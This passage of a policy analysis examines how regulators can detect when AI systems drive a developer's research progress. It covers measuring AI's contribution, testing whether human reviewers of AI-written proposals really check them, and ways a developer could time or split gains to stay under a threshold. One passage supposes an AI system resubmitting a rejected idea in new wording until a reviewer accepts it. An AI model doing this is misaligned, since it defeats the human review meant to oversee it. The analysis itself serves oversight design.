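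In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a process split between two organisations. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores that predicted whether people would repay their debts. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, applicants could be left without an explanation of the score, because the lender had not calculated it and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

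The same reasoning could apply to an AI-assistance threshold. If a committee nearly always adopts an AI system's ranking of experiments, the choice is made when the system produces the ranking, regardless of who signs the minutes. This is true whether or not the ranking is accurate. A lender may draw strongly on a score because it is reliable, and a research team may adopt an AI system's proposals for the same reason.

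The "solely automated" test itself would be a bad model for attribution. It is all or nothing, so review by one competent person with real authority can put a decision outside the restriction. That makes sense when the aim is to protect a loan applicant from a decision no person has considered. But in the worked example, the test would let a developer remove all 7 points by hiring good reviewers, even though the AI system had supplied every idea.

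### How often reviewers accept faulty advice

The published test most similar to research approval comes from software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent and had to approve its commands. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

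The exact figure warrants caution because Anthropic was arguing for an automated checker that caught 89% of the same commands, and because the testers were not protecting their own projects. In Anthropic's usage data, users approve 97% of requests to run individual commands but reject 39% of the plans Claude submits. Research proposals are more like plans, so reviewers may well examine them more closely than individual commands.

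In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people who could consult a chatbot while solving reasoning puzzles. The researchers secretly controlled whether it answered correctly. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one experiment with 359 participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was correct and 79.8% of the time when it was faulty. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that, compared with people working alone, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the AI was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

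In another of the experiments, a 20-cent bonus and immediate feedback raised the rejection rate for faulty advice from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. But a researcher who approves a training method may wait weeks for feedback, and may never learn what a rejected alternative would have done.

Expertise also helps, but not enough to rely on. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses an earlier study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

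Other evidence suggests that people do not always over-rely on automated output, a tendency called automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with members of the US Military Academy and classed only 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other as following incorrect advice. Both groups disregarded correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. The four without it all used experts on tasks that matched their work. Where studies with such experts did find the bias, it was much weaker.

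Researchers at a frontier developer are experts with a stake in the result, so an assessor should not assume that they defer as often as people solving puzzles for pay. The conditions of review may matter as much as the people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's errors when doing so took extra effort. If a reviewer can approve with one click but must write a page to reject, the form encourages nominal sign-off.

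### What Clymer and colleagues require

In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". They don't set a test for approval, but they do say what people should know by the time AI agents automate most internal research.

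Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train their systems, test them and establish that they are safe. They should also not rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. By this standard, a reviewer who approves a safety-relevant change after reading only an AI-written summary has probably not done enough.

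Clymer and colleagues define the point at which AI automates most research using something close to a but-for test, although their aim was to prevent accidents and sabotage rather than to divide credit. A developer reaches this point when giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. Human approval of each step would not change whether the developer had reached it.

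### Tests of a review process

To check whether approval is real, an assessor can start with the time spent per decision. A reviewer who clears 200 proposals in a 40-hour week has an average of 12 minutes for each, including any time spent checking the experiments behind them. If a proposal takes an hour to read, the approval was nominal or someone else did the reading. Long review times are weaker evidence of care. Chan and colleagues note, about time tracking in general, that software cannot record mental effort or thinking done away from the screen, and that it may count time when a window was open but nobody was thinking.

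The rate at which reviewers change proposals is just as easy to collect but easier to manipulate, because a developer could tell reviewers to alter something in every proposal. The assessor should take a random sample of altered proposals, run the versions from before and after review at small scale, and see whether the changes made a difference. The assessor should also sample rejections and check whether they made a difference, because an AI system can resubmit a rejected idea in slightly different words until someone accepts it.

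Asking reviewers to explain their choices takes more work. The interview should take place soon after the decision, and the reviewer should not have access to the AI system or its memo. The interviewer can ask which alternatives the reviewer considered, what result would have changed the decision, and what the method would do in a larger run. A reviewer who can't answer probably didn't decide much. Good answers show that the reviewer understood the proposal, but they may still have contributed nothing to it.

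The planted-fault test gives the most direct evidence. An outsider writes proposals with known flaws, such as a comparison against a badly tuned baseline or test questions that have leaked into the training data, and inserts them into the normal queue. The developer should not write them because it could make the flaws too obvious. The reviewers should not know which proposals are planted, and someone must withdraw any they approve before the company acts on them. The flaws should vary in how hard they are to spot and appear both early and late in long sessions.

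The queue should also contain some unusual proposals that are known to work. A reviewer who rejects 30% of everything at random will catch about 6 of 20 faulty proposals and look fairly independent, but will reject sound proposals just as often. The useful figure is the rejection rate for faulty proposals minus the rejection rate for sound ones. It is zero for the random reviewer and 100 percentage points for a perfect one.

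### A reviewer who approves 194 of 200

Suppose the 7 disputed points rest on 200 proposals, and the reviewer approved 194 of them. That 97% approval rate might only mean that the proposals were good. If seven or eight of them were faulty, a reviewer who catches 80% of faults would reject about six.

An outsider then plants 20 faulty proposals, and the reviewer approves 17, a catch rate of 15%. Twenty is a small sample, but a reviewer who caught half of all faults would catch three or fewer only about once in 800 tests. Even if all six earlier rejections were mistakes, the reviewer rejected only about 3% of sound proposals, so the rejection rate for faulty proposals is about 12 to 15 points higher than for sound ones.

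That review filters very little. If 20 of the original 200 proposals were faulty, a reviewer with this catch rate would let 17 through, and the share of faulty proposals would fall from 10% to 8.8% (17 of 194). The developer cannot plausibly claim that this person's approval shaped the 7 points.

The 194 approvals don't help the developer even if the reviewer approved nearly everything because the proposals were excellent. In that case, the AI system was doing excellent research, which is what the threshold is meant to detect, so AI's contribution stays at 12 points and the review starts.

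A better score would not have moved the points, because tests of review do not measure who had the idea. If the reviewer had caught all 20 planted faults, the company would have good evidence of real oversight, and the reviewer would deserve credit for any losses the rejections prevented, but the successful proposals would still have come from the AI system. A poor score does not rule out a human contribution either. A reviewer who approves 17 faulty proposals may have given the AI system the central idea months earlier and asked it to work out the details. Only evidence from before the proposal existed, such as dated notes and the original instructions, can show that.

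## Catching gains spread over reporting periods

A developer can credit every gain to its true cause and still stay under a limit if it controls when each gain counts. In the worked example, AI's but-for contribution was 12 index points in a year with a limit of 10. Suppose those points came from two AI-found training methods worth 6 points each, and the developer had both by early December. It uses one in a model finished on December 20 and saves the other for a model finished on January 10. Each reporting period then contains 6 AI points, so neither triggers a review. The developer has reported both gains accurately and delayed the second by three weeks.

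Holding gains back only moves points into a later year. If AI's contribution alternates between 12 and 8 points a year, a developer can even it out at 10 and never exceed the 10-point limit. If the contribution grows from 12 to 16 to 22, the developer can move 2 points from the first year into the second, but it would then have to hold back 8 of the second year's 18 points' worth of better methods to stay within the limit. Postponement can therefore work indefinitely when AI's contribution is steady and close to the limit, but for only about a year when it is accelerating. Even a year is a serious delay for a rule meant to start a review early in a feedback loop.

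Nobody has shown that any developer times its releases for this purpose, and the same pattern often has ordinary causes. A method found in October may have to wait for the next large training run, and companies plan launches around customers and competitors.

### Choosing the date that counts

A training method can be dated to when an AI system found it, when small tests confirmed it, when staff first used a model trained with it, or when the public got that model. The release date is the easiest to manipulate, because the developer can benefit from the model internally while delaying its release. Confirmation in small tests is harder to postpone, but at that point nobody knows how much the method will help at full scale.

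A workable compromise is to count a gain when staff first use a model that contains it, and to require each report to list methods that the developer has confirmed but not yet used. In the example, the December report would list the second method, so the regulator would know to expect another gain.

Small releases create a similar problem if the limit applies to each model separately. A developer could deliver the same 12 points in four releases of 3 points each. A yearly total catches this, but checking only for a large improvement over the previous model misses it.

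Anthropic's rule for releases between its regular risk reports could catch or miss gradual gains, depending on how often it publishes analyses. The company must publish an analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. Suppose "significantly" means 5 points and each release gains 3. If the company publishes no analysis with the first release, the second is 6 points ahead of the last analysed model and requires one. But a short analysis with every release would reset the baseline each time, so no release would be more than 3 points ahead. Drafters should therefore let only a full review reset the baseline.

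### Models used only inside the company

A rule that counts released models will miss gains in a model the developer never releases. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed Model 2, which was more capable than its best public model at the time, Claude Mythos 5. Staff used Model 2 to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them.

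A general capability index may also understate how much such a model helps with research. Mowshowitz notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, or about a month of progress. But it scored 62.8% on the CoBench diagnosis test, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that the company hadn't given Model 2 the general skills that would have raised its index score. If so, a regulator watching the index would have seen a small gain, while the developer had a much better assistant for building its next model.

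Leaving out internal models can also hide a change in pace. In a commentary on METR's November assessment, Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability at Mythos, with no other change in pace. Adding the internal models rules out that explanation and raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

Anthropic's policy covers some internal models. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, describing its models as of a coverage date no more than 30 days before publication. The report must include every public model, as well as any internal model that Anthropic has determined could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. Any internal model that the company deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. If Anthropic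 determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

The August report used the full 30 days, coming out on August 14 and covering the period to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It therefore did not have to cover a model that staff first used on July 16. If the next report took the full six months, it would appear in mid-February, seven months after staff began using that model. At double the old pace, seven months is enough for 14 months' worth of progress. The 30-day rule could shorten the wait, but the 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination. A regulator could count from when staff first use the model, which would leave less to the developer's judgement.

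There is no sign that Anthropic kept Model 2 internal to avoid its threshold. The company itself disclosed the model, and its test for a doubled pace has no exemption for unreleased models.

### Baselines that absorb AI's help

Suppose a developer gained 10 points a year before AI was much help, and AI then raises the pace to 13, 17 and 22 points in successive years. If the threshold is a doubling of the previous year's pace, the developer never crosses it, because each year's pace is only about 1.3 times the last. The pace has more than doubled by the third year when compared with the original 10 points. If it then levels off at 22, a comparison with the previous year shows no acceleration, although AI supplies more than half of the progress.

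A moving baseline can arise innocently, because analysts usually fit trends to recent data. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reasons that if its capability index shows no acceleration, it can be reasonably sure that AI is not accelerating progress. This inference holds only if AI contributed little during the earlier comparison period and no slowdown from other causes has offset its effect since.

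People can also describe the same finding with different baselines. METR estimated in November that the pace had roughly doubled. Mowshowitz gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025, Cotra gives it as the twelve months before October 2025, and AP (2026) reported that development was about twice as fast as a year earlier. If the pace was already rising in 2025, a shorter and later comparison period would give a lower ratio, so a rule should state the dates of the period it uses.

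Anthropic's threshold uses a fixed baseline, the fastest extended progress made without significant AI contributions. Years with significant AI help are excluded, even if they come to seem normal. This progress must also span at least three model generations, so a single lucky jump cannot raise the baseline. OpenAI fixes its baseline more simply, by comparing progress with 2024.

The weak point in Anthropic's version is that someone must decide which years lacked significant AI help. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates that Mythos Preview gained about 8 index points in two months, which would previously have taken roughly six months. Doubling the old pace of 15.5 points a year would require 31. But if the developer credits the faster progress since Claude Opus 4.5 to people, and that pace of 28.8 points a year lasts for three generations, it becomes the fastest pace without significant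 AI help, and doubling it would require 57.6. Crediting people would then lower the gain attributed to AI this year and raise the threshold for every later year.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that Anthropic, in its August report, was fairly confident that causes other than AI had produced the 2025 speedup, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends. On that account, only part of the fast period belongs in the baseline. A drafter can avoid arguing over how much by writing the baseline into the rule as a number of points per year that only the regulator can change.

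A fixed number requires a stable index, but benchmarks go out of date. Developers should therefore keep their old models in working order so that an assessor can run old and new models on the same tests.

### The generations argument

In April 2026, Anthropic had to explain why the steeper trend leading to Mythos Preview did not mean that the model had crossed its threshold. Besides citing interviews and productivity estimates, it argued, "The measurement looks backward; the threshold looks forward." Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, and Mythos Preview's own help would show up in its successors, which did not yet exist. Even if AI had caused the steeper trend, Anthropic wrote, it would implicate a different model from the one being assessed.

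This is sound as a point about one model, because the amount of AI help used to build a model doesn't determine how good a researcher it will be. Staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview for at most six weeks when the system card came out, so there was little to observe about its effect on later models. Anthropic also assessed that effect separately and did not rely on the generations argument alone.

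The difficulty appears when a developer uses the argument at every release. Suppose model A helps to build B, B helps to build C, and C helps to build D. AI help adds 4 points to B, 8 to C and 12 to D. The developer truthfully attributes the 4 points to A when it assesses B, the 8 to B when it assesses C, and the 12 to C when it assesses D. The 12 points are over the limit, but the developer has already cleared C, and it clears D because D has not helped to build anything yet. It therefore never counts the 12 points against any model.

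To prevent this, each report has to cover past gains as well as expected ones. In the report on D, the developer should reopen the assessment of C and record the 12 points there, which should trigger any duty that follows. The developer should also forecast how much D will add to E, so that it can compare the forecast with the result in the next report. If it forecast 5 points for C and then measured 12, the regulator has good reason to doubt its forecast for D.

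Anthropic already does some of this. Its policy requires its reports to revisit decisions to use certain models internally between reports, and Mowshowitz points out that the August report revised one of February's risk ratings from "very low" to "low". But Zinner reports that the company told investors on November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

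Looking back model by model has its own problems. C may be out of use by the time anyone measures its contribution, and several models may have helped at once, as Mythos 5 and Model 2 did. Counting together all the help that the developer's AI systems gave during the period is simpler.

For example, Anthropic announced in another filing for investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company's research is heading.

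Under Anthropic's policy, whether the company must obtain outside review of a heavily redacted risk report depends on whether the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether that duty applies. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. It does not seem to have been trying to avoid review, since it made its determination before measurements required it and had already given METR a fuller version of the August report. A drafter can close the gap by tying the duty to the developer rather than to a particular model.

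### Comparing the remedies

The table shows four patterns under three ways of adding up gains, each with a limit of 10 AI points. The fixed period is a calendar year. The rolling window covers the latest 12 months and moves forward with every new model. The running total covers everything since a fixed starting date. The developer measures it by removing all AI-found changes since that date from its current training recipe.

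| Pattern of AI gains | Fixed year | Rolling 12 months | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points in December, 6 in January | No review | Review | Review |
| 6 points in December, 6 more thirteen months later | No review | No review | Review |
| 0.8 points every month | No review (9.6 a year) | No review | Review in month 13 |
| One method worth 4 points when adopted and 11 two years later, on more compute | No review | No review | Review |

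Fixed reporting periods are predictable and take little work, but a developer can get around them by delaying an improvement until the next period begins. A rolling one-year window removes that advantage. To avoid a review, the developer would have to keep two improvements more than a year apart, which could set it back far more than the review would. A rolling window still misses gains that accumulate slowly. It also requires the developer to measure gains whenever staff get a new model, and some of those gains will be smaller than the measurement error.

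The last row follows from the finding that some methods help more in larger training runs. The developer credits 4 points to AI in the year it adopts the AI-found method. It later trains on more compute without adding another AI-found method, so the other 7 points the method contributes appear to come from compute. Only a test that removes the old method from the current recipe will show that they come from the method.

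A running total is the hardest of the three to evade, but it becomes less reliable over time. After several years, people will have built so much on top of the AI-found methods that removing them may break the recipe. By then, people would also have found some of those methods without AI. And with a limit of 10 points, even a developer that gets 2 points a year from AI will trigger a review in its sixth year. A drafter could set the running total's limit at 20 and restart the count after each completed review. The developer that gains 0.8 points a month would then face a review in month 26, and the rolling window would still catch sudden bursts.

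A general clause against splitting lets the regulator combine gains that belong together even if no counting rule covers them. It might apply if a developer moved an AI-found method into an affiliated company and licensed it back the following year. Its weakness is that neither side knows in advance what the regulator will combine. Drafters also have to specify whether the developer's purpose matters, and two older bodies of law differ on this point.

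### Cash deposits and divided projects

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and must add together transactions they know were made by or for the same person on the same business day. Breaking up cash transactions to avoid the report is a crime called structuring, even if the money is legal. A shopkeeper who deposits $9,000 every Friday because those are the week's takings commits no offence, but would commit one by choosing that sum to avoid the report.

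Proving purpose can be difficult. In Ratzlaf v. United States (1994), a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 arrived with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report the payment. He went from bank to bank buying cashier's checks for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court reversed his conviction 5–4 because the government had not proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement the same year, but prosecutors must still prove that the defendant meant to evade the report. Juries may infer this from a pattern of transactions. In United States v. MacPherson (2005), a federal appeals court reinstated a guilty verdict against a man who had deposited about $250,000 in 32 transactions, each under $10,000.

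Patterns can mislead, however. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of cases in which the tax authority had seized money for suspected structuring. The money came from legal activity in 91% of the cases where its source was clear. Investigators apparently did not pursue some owners' reasonable explanations for their deposits.

European Union law requires governments to assess projects that are likely to affect the environment significantly. For many kinds of project, governments may use size thresholds to decide which ones qualify. In Commission v Ireland (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered several Irish thresholds, including one of 70 hectares for new forests, counted over three years for each developer. Several developers could plant neighbouring forests, each within 70 hectares, and nobody would have to assess their combined effect.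 The Court ruled that Ireland had to take account of cumulative effects, and that splitting projects must not defeat the purpose of the law.

In Commission v Spain (2004), the Spanish government argued that it did not need to assess work on a 13-kilometre stretch of railway. The Court treated the stretch as part of a line of about 250 kilometres between Valencia and Tarragona. It reasoned that authorities could otherwise avoid the law on any long railway by dividing it into short sections. The Court did not require proof in either case that anyone had divided a project to escape assessment.

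An effects test needs a way to decide which projects belong together. In Wingfield v Canterbury City Council (2019), an English court applying rules derived from the EU law listed factors for deciding this, including whether the projects have a common owner, whether the authority is deciding on them at the same time, whether one depends on the other to function, and whether each would be worth carrying out alone.

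### Combining gains without punishing staged releases

The European approach suits the trigger for a review because the feedback loop is equally strong whether a developer delayed a method to avoid the rule or because its computers were busy. A regulator can check the combined effect by adding up dated gains. Motives are harder to prove, since the evidence may exist only in private messages and a developer will nearly always have a plausible commercial reason for its schedule. The regulator should therefore combine all of a developer's AI gains, including those of its affiliates, without having to show why they arrived separately.

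Penalties should depend partly on the developer's purpose. A developer whose combined gains exceed the limit owes a review, but has done nothing wrong if it reported them accurately. If its records show that a manager moved a method from December to January to stay under the limit, an extra penalty is reasonable. If the threshold triggers a halt, combining gains has much more serious consequences, so the drafter might require a closer connection between the gains, using factors like those in the Canterbury case.

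Staged releases are often good safety practice. Anthropic, for example, first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A rule that discouraged such caution would do harm. Dating gains from first internal use solves most of the problem, because the developer can then delay public release without changing its total.

The developer should also count each gain only once. If it puts a method worth 6 points into a limited preview in March, a smaller model in June and a general release in September, it should record 6 points in March and add more only if the method produces a bigger gain at a larger scale. A developer that wants further protection could file its training schedule with the regulator before it knows what the new methods are worth. In the opening example, a schedule filed in June that already planned the second model for January would be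 good evidence of ordinary planning. The review would still start on January 10, when the rolling total reached 12, but the developer would owe no penalty.

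## Choosing who must prove the cause

Tests of what caused a capability gain often produce a range instead of a single figure, but someone still has to decide whether the developer crossed the threshold. The same evidence can lead to different decisions, depending on who bears the burden of proof and how high the standard is.

### Four ways to assign the burden

In the worked example, the developer is over the 10-point limit if compute alone would have given it fewer than 8 of its 18 points. Until someone reruns last year's recipe on this year's compute, any figure from 5 to 12 is equally likely on the evidence, so the chance that the developer is over the limit is about 43%. A rerun would narrow the range to between 5 and 7 and show that the developer is over the limit.

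Under the most lenient rule, the regulator must prove that AI caused the gain. The regulator loses at 43%, so the developer has no reason to pay for the rerun.

A somewhat stricter rule could split the burden of proof, making the developer produce the evidence and leaving the regulator to persuade. *Economics of Evidence and Proof* distinguishes the burden of production, which is the duty to come forward with evidence about a fact, from the burden of persuasion, which concerns how certain the decision-maker must be. If the developer only has to hand over existing files, the range may stay at 5 to 12 and the regulator still loses, but if the developer must carry out the rerun, the regulator wins.

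A rebuttable presumption that AI caused any gain above a baseline is stricter still. If the regulator sets the baseline at 7 points a year, it may attribute the other 11 points to AI and start a review, unless the developer shows that compute alone would have given at least 8. Setting the baseline too high would make this presumption useless. If the regulator used the developer's fastest year without AI, when the gain was 12 points, the presumption would cover only 6 points and no review would start, even though AI contributed 12.

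Fist and colleagues mention, only as an illustration, a threshold based on the pace of capability improvement itself. A presumption works much like such a rule, but a developer can rebut it by showing that its pace had another cause.

Under the strictest arrangement, the developer may not release the model or train its successor until it proves that it is under the limit. It needs this proof even in years of slow progress, so no baseline is necessary. If the regulator does nothing, the developer has to wait, whereas under the other three arrangements it can carry on.

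The table shows what happens in the example under two standards of proof. The range is still 5 to 12, except where the rule requires a rerun.

| Arrangement | More likely than not | At least 90% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator must prove a crossing | No review | No review |
| Developer hands over existing files, regulator must persuade | No review | No review |
| Developer must carry out the rerun, regulator must persuade | Review | Review |
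| Presumption above 7 points, developer must rebut it | No review | Review |
| Developer must prove it is under the limit before going ahead | Approval | No approval |

Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the presumption changes nothing in this case, because the developer can rebut it without running an experiment, by pointing out that 57% of the range is at or above 8. Shifting the burden under that standard changes the outcome only when the evidence is tied or nobody offers any. Under a 90% standard, it changes the outcome whenever the chance of a crossing is between 10% and 90%. A drafter who reverses the burden but keeps the ordinary civil standard may achieve very little.

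A low standard of proof can also have much the same effect as reversing the burden. If the regulator only has to show that there is at least a 10% chance the developer crossed the limit, the result is nearly the same as if the developer had to show at least a 90% chance that it stayed under. The main differences are who pays for the evidence and who loses if there is none.

### How Anthropic's wording changed

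Anthropic rewrote its threshold for automated research twice in 2026, and each version required different findings. The table compares versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (all 2026).

| Version and date | Finding about pace | Finding about cause | Finding about what comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 24 | A model "could compress" two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | None required separately | None |
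| 3.1, April 2 | Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as expected without significant AI contributions | It is "plausible" that the doubling is substantially attributable to automation | The trend "could lead to even greater acceleration" |
| 3.4, July 8 | As in 3.1, and also twice the fastest extended pace seen without such contributions | As in 3.1 | The trend "seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration" |

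Version 3.0 needed no separate test of cause because its trigger was already something an AI model could do. Version 3.1 introduced the word "plausible", and later versions have kept it. The July revision instead made the threshold harder to cross by adding a second comparison for pace and replacing "could" with "seems likely". Anthropic listed each revision in a public changelog.

"Plausible" is a low standard, and it favours caution. Someone who thought there was a 20% chance that automation had caused a doubling could reasonably call it plausible. But the word applies only to the cause. Anthropic must still "observe or expect" the doubling itself, and METR's November range of 1.3 to 3 times left that open to dispute. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the pace has doubled and, if it has, an 80% chance that automation was the main reason. The cause is easily plausible, yet the chance that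 both statements are true is only 40%. A developer that could not successfully dispute the cause could dispute the pace instead. Drafters can prevent this by applying one standard to the whole question of whether automation has caused a doubling.

Anthropic's policy also counts the threshold as met only "if we determine" that it is. The October 2024 version of the policy required an "affirmative case" that models were sufficiently far from the company's thresholds. That put the burden of proof on the staff who wanted to go ahead, although their colleagues judged whether they had met it. Today a third party reviews about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but only for "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". No outsider could overrule the company if it decided that an AI cause was implausible.

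A low standard gives outsiders little protection unless the person applying it is willing to rule against the company. Anthropic ruled against itself in November when it announced, before its measurements required it to, that it had met the threshold, but a statute shouldn't rely on every developer doing the same.

### Setting the standard from the costs of error

A drafter can derive the standard of proof from what each kind of mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that the developer has crossed the threshold. Let K be the cost of halting a developer that has not crossed it, and L the cost of missing a crossing. If the regulator acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − q, so the expected cost is (1 − q)K. If it does nothing, the expected cost is qL. Acting is better when qL is greater than (1 − q)K, or equivalently when

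q > K/(K + L).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the regulator should order a halt when q is above 0.5. If a missed crossing is nine times as harmful as a wrongful halt, it should do so when q is above 0.1. In the worked example, where q is 0.43, a halt is justified if a missed crossing is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as a wrongful halt.

A review is much cheaper than a halt, so it needs less proof. Suppose a wrongful halt would cost $2 billion, and a halt after a real crossing would avert $2 billion of harm. The standard of proof for a halt is then a probability of 0.5. Suppose also that a wrongful review would cost $20 million, and a review after a real crossing would avert a tenth as much harm as a halt, or $200 million. The standard for a review is then 20 ÷ (20 + 200), or about 0.09. "Plausible" is a reasonable description of 9%, so Anthropic's word suits a rule that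 starts a review better than one that stops development.

Nobody knows L with any precision, since it includes the risk of catastrophe. Someone who thinks L equals K will want a standard of 0.5, while someone who thinks L is 99 times K will want 0.01. The formula can't settle that disagreement, but it does show that they disagree about the size of L relative to K. Legislators should choose the standard before a case arises, because a regulator that chose it afterwards could pick whichever one produced the result it wanted.

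Kaplow (2012) develops this reasoning more fully in *Burden of Proof*. The reasoning applies to decisions about future conduct, such as whether to grant a licence, approve a drug or permit a merger. A driving examiner should require more certainty that an applicant is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before granting an ordinary licence. The more-likely-than-not standard does not adjust for such differences in harm, so it is the best choice only if wrongly granting permission happens to do as much harm as wrongly refusing it.

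Kaplow also shows that the right decision depends heavily on how common harmful cases are. Suppose a piece of evidence is three times as likely to appear when a developer has crossed the limit as when it hasn't. If developers cross the limit in one year out of ten, this evidence raises the probability of a crossing to 25%. If they cross it in half of all years, the probability rises to 75%. As AI systems take over more research, crossings become more likely, so the same ambiguous evidence should more readily support a finding that the developer crossed the limit.

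The formula is a poor guide to punishing a developer for a false account. Penalties work by influencing what people do beforehand, so the best standard of proof depends on how many harmful acts the penalty would deter and how many harmless ones it would discourage. Kaplow finds that these effects have almost nothing to do with whether guilt is more likely than not in a particular case. A rule can therefore allow a review on weak evidence but require strong evidence for a fine.

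### Who can prove it most cheaply

Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, treat the burden of proof, meaning the duty to produce evidence, as a way to keep down the cost of a dispute. In their model, the side with the burden presents evidence only if the evidence helps its case, and the other side presents nothing. The expected cost of giving one side the burden is therefore that side's cost of proof multiplied by the chance that the facts support its case.

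Suppose the regulator would have to spend $30 million on access, engineers and chips to prove that a developer crossed the threshold, while the developer could prove the opposite for $5 million. Suppose also that each would pay for proof only when its claim was true. With a 43% chance of a crossing, the expected cost is 0.43 × 30 = $12.9 million if the regulator has the burden of proof and 0.57 × 5 = about $2.9 million if the developer has it. The developer should therefore have the burden unless the chance of a crossing is below one in seven.

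Similarly, when the American tax authority claims that someone has underpaid, the taxpayer generally has the burden of proof in tax court. Hay and Spier explain this by the taxpayer's better access to evidence about their own finances. An AI developer has at least as great an advantage over its regulator in access to evidence.

But Hay and Spier assume that both sides know what the evidence contains and that the court sees either all of it or none. A regulator seldom knows what is in a developer's files, and a developer that ran twenty small experiments might show only the five that helped. The side that can easily prove its case can often easily mislead too, so whoever bears the burden should have to follow a prescribed method and report every run.

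Sanchirico's *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens* (2008) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Sanchirico asks which assignment of the burden of proof gives people the strongest incentive to behave well before any dispute, and finds that when a dispute concerns one side's own behaviour, the other side should have the burden. Courts usually do this, for example by requiring an injured person to prove that the defendant was negligent. On this view, a regulator should have to prove what the developer did.

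The two papers disagree partly because Hay and Spier want to make disputes cheaper to resolve, while Sanchirico wants to encourage good conduct. A review under an AI-assistance threshold is meant to find out whether a feedback loop has begun, not to punish a developer for using AI, so the cost and quality of the evidence matter most. Sanchirico's argument has more force when the regulator wants to fine a developer for lying, and in that case the regulator should bear the burden of proof.

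### When silence is bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why people who can prove good news will usually disclose it, so that silence suggests bad news. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) gives the example of a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace has low lifetime costs. A sensible buyer wonders which figures are missing from the chart.

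Suppose AI contributed 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 points at five developers, and each wants outsiders to think its figure is low. If outsiders assume that a silent developer has the average figure of 8, those with 2 and 5 will publish. The average of the rest is then 11, so the developer with 8 publishes too. That raises the average to 12.5, so the developer with 11 publishes. Only the developer with 14 has nothing to gain by publishing, and outsiders can infer that it is silent because its figure is the highest.

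A threshold can stop this process before it starts. With a limit of 10, two of the five developers are over, so if all five stay silent, the chance that any one of them has crossed is 40%. A regulator that needs a chance above 50% to act will leave them all alone, so none has a reason to publish anything. If the rule instead treats silence as a crossing, the developers with 2, 5 and 8 will come forward, and the other two will face a review. Hay and Spier note that a burden of proof can be seen as a way of choosing between stable outcomes like these. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that when the parties can distort the evidence, the usual rules can lead to efficient or inefficient outcomes, and that telling courts who has the burden helps to coordinate everyone on an efficient one.

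Silence is weaker evidence that a developer has crossed the threshold if the developer might never have run the experiments. Suppose 40% of developers have crossed and stay silent, and 30% of the others are silent because they never ran the experiments. Of every 100 developers, 40 + 18 = 58 are silent, and 40 of those have crossed. Silence therefore raises the probability that a developer has crossed from 40% to 69%, which may justify a review but leaves a large chance of error. If every developer has to run the experiments, refusing to show the results is much stronger evidence.

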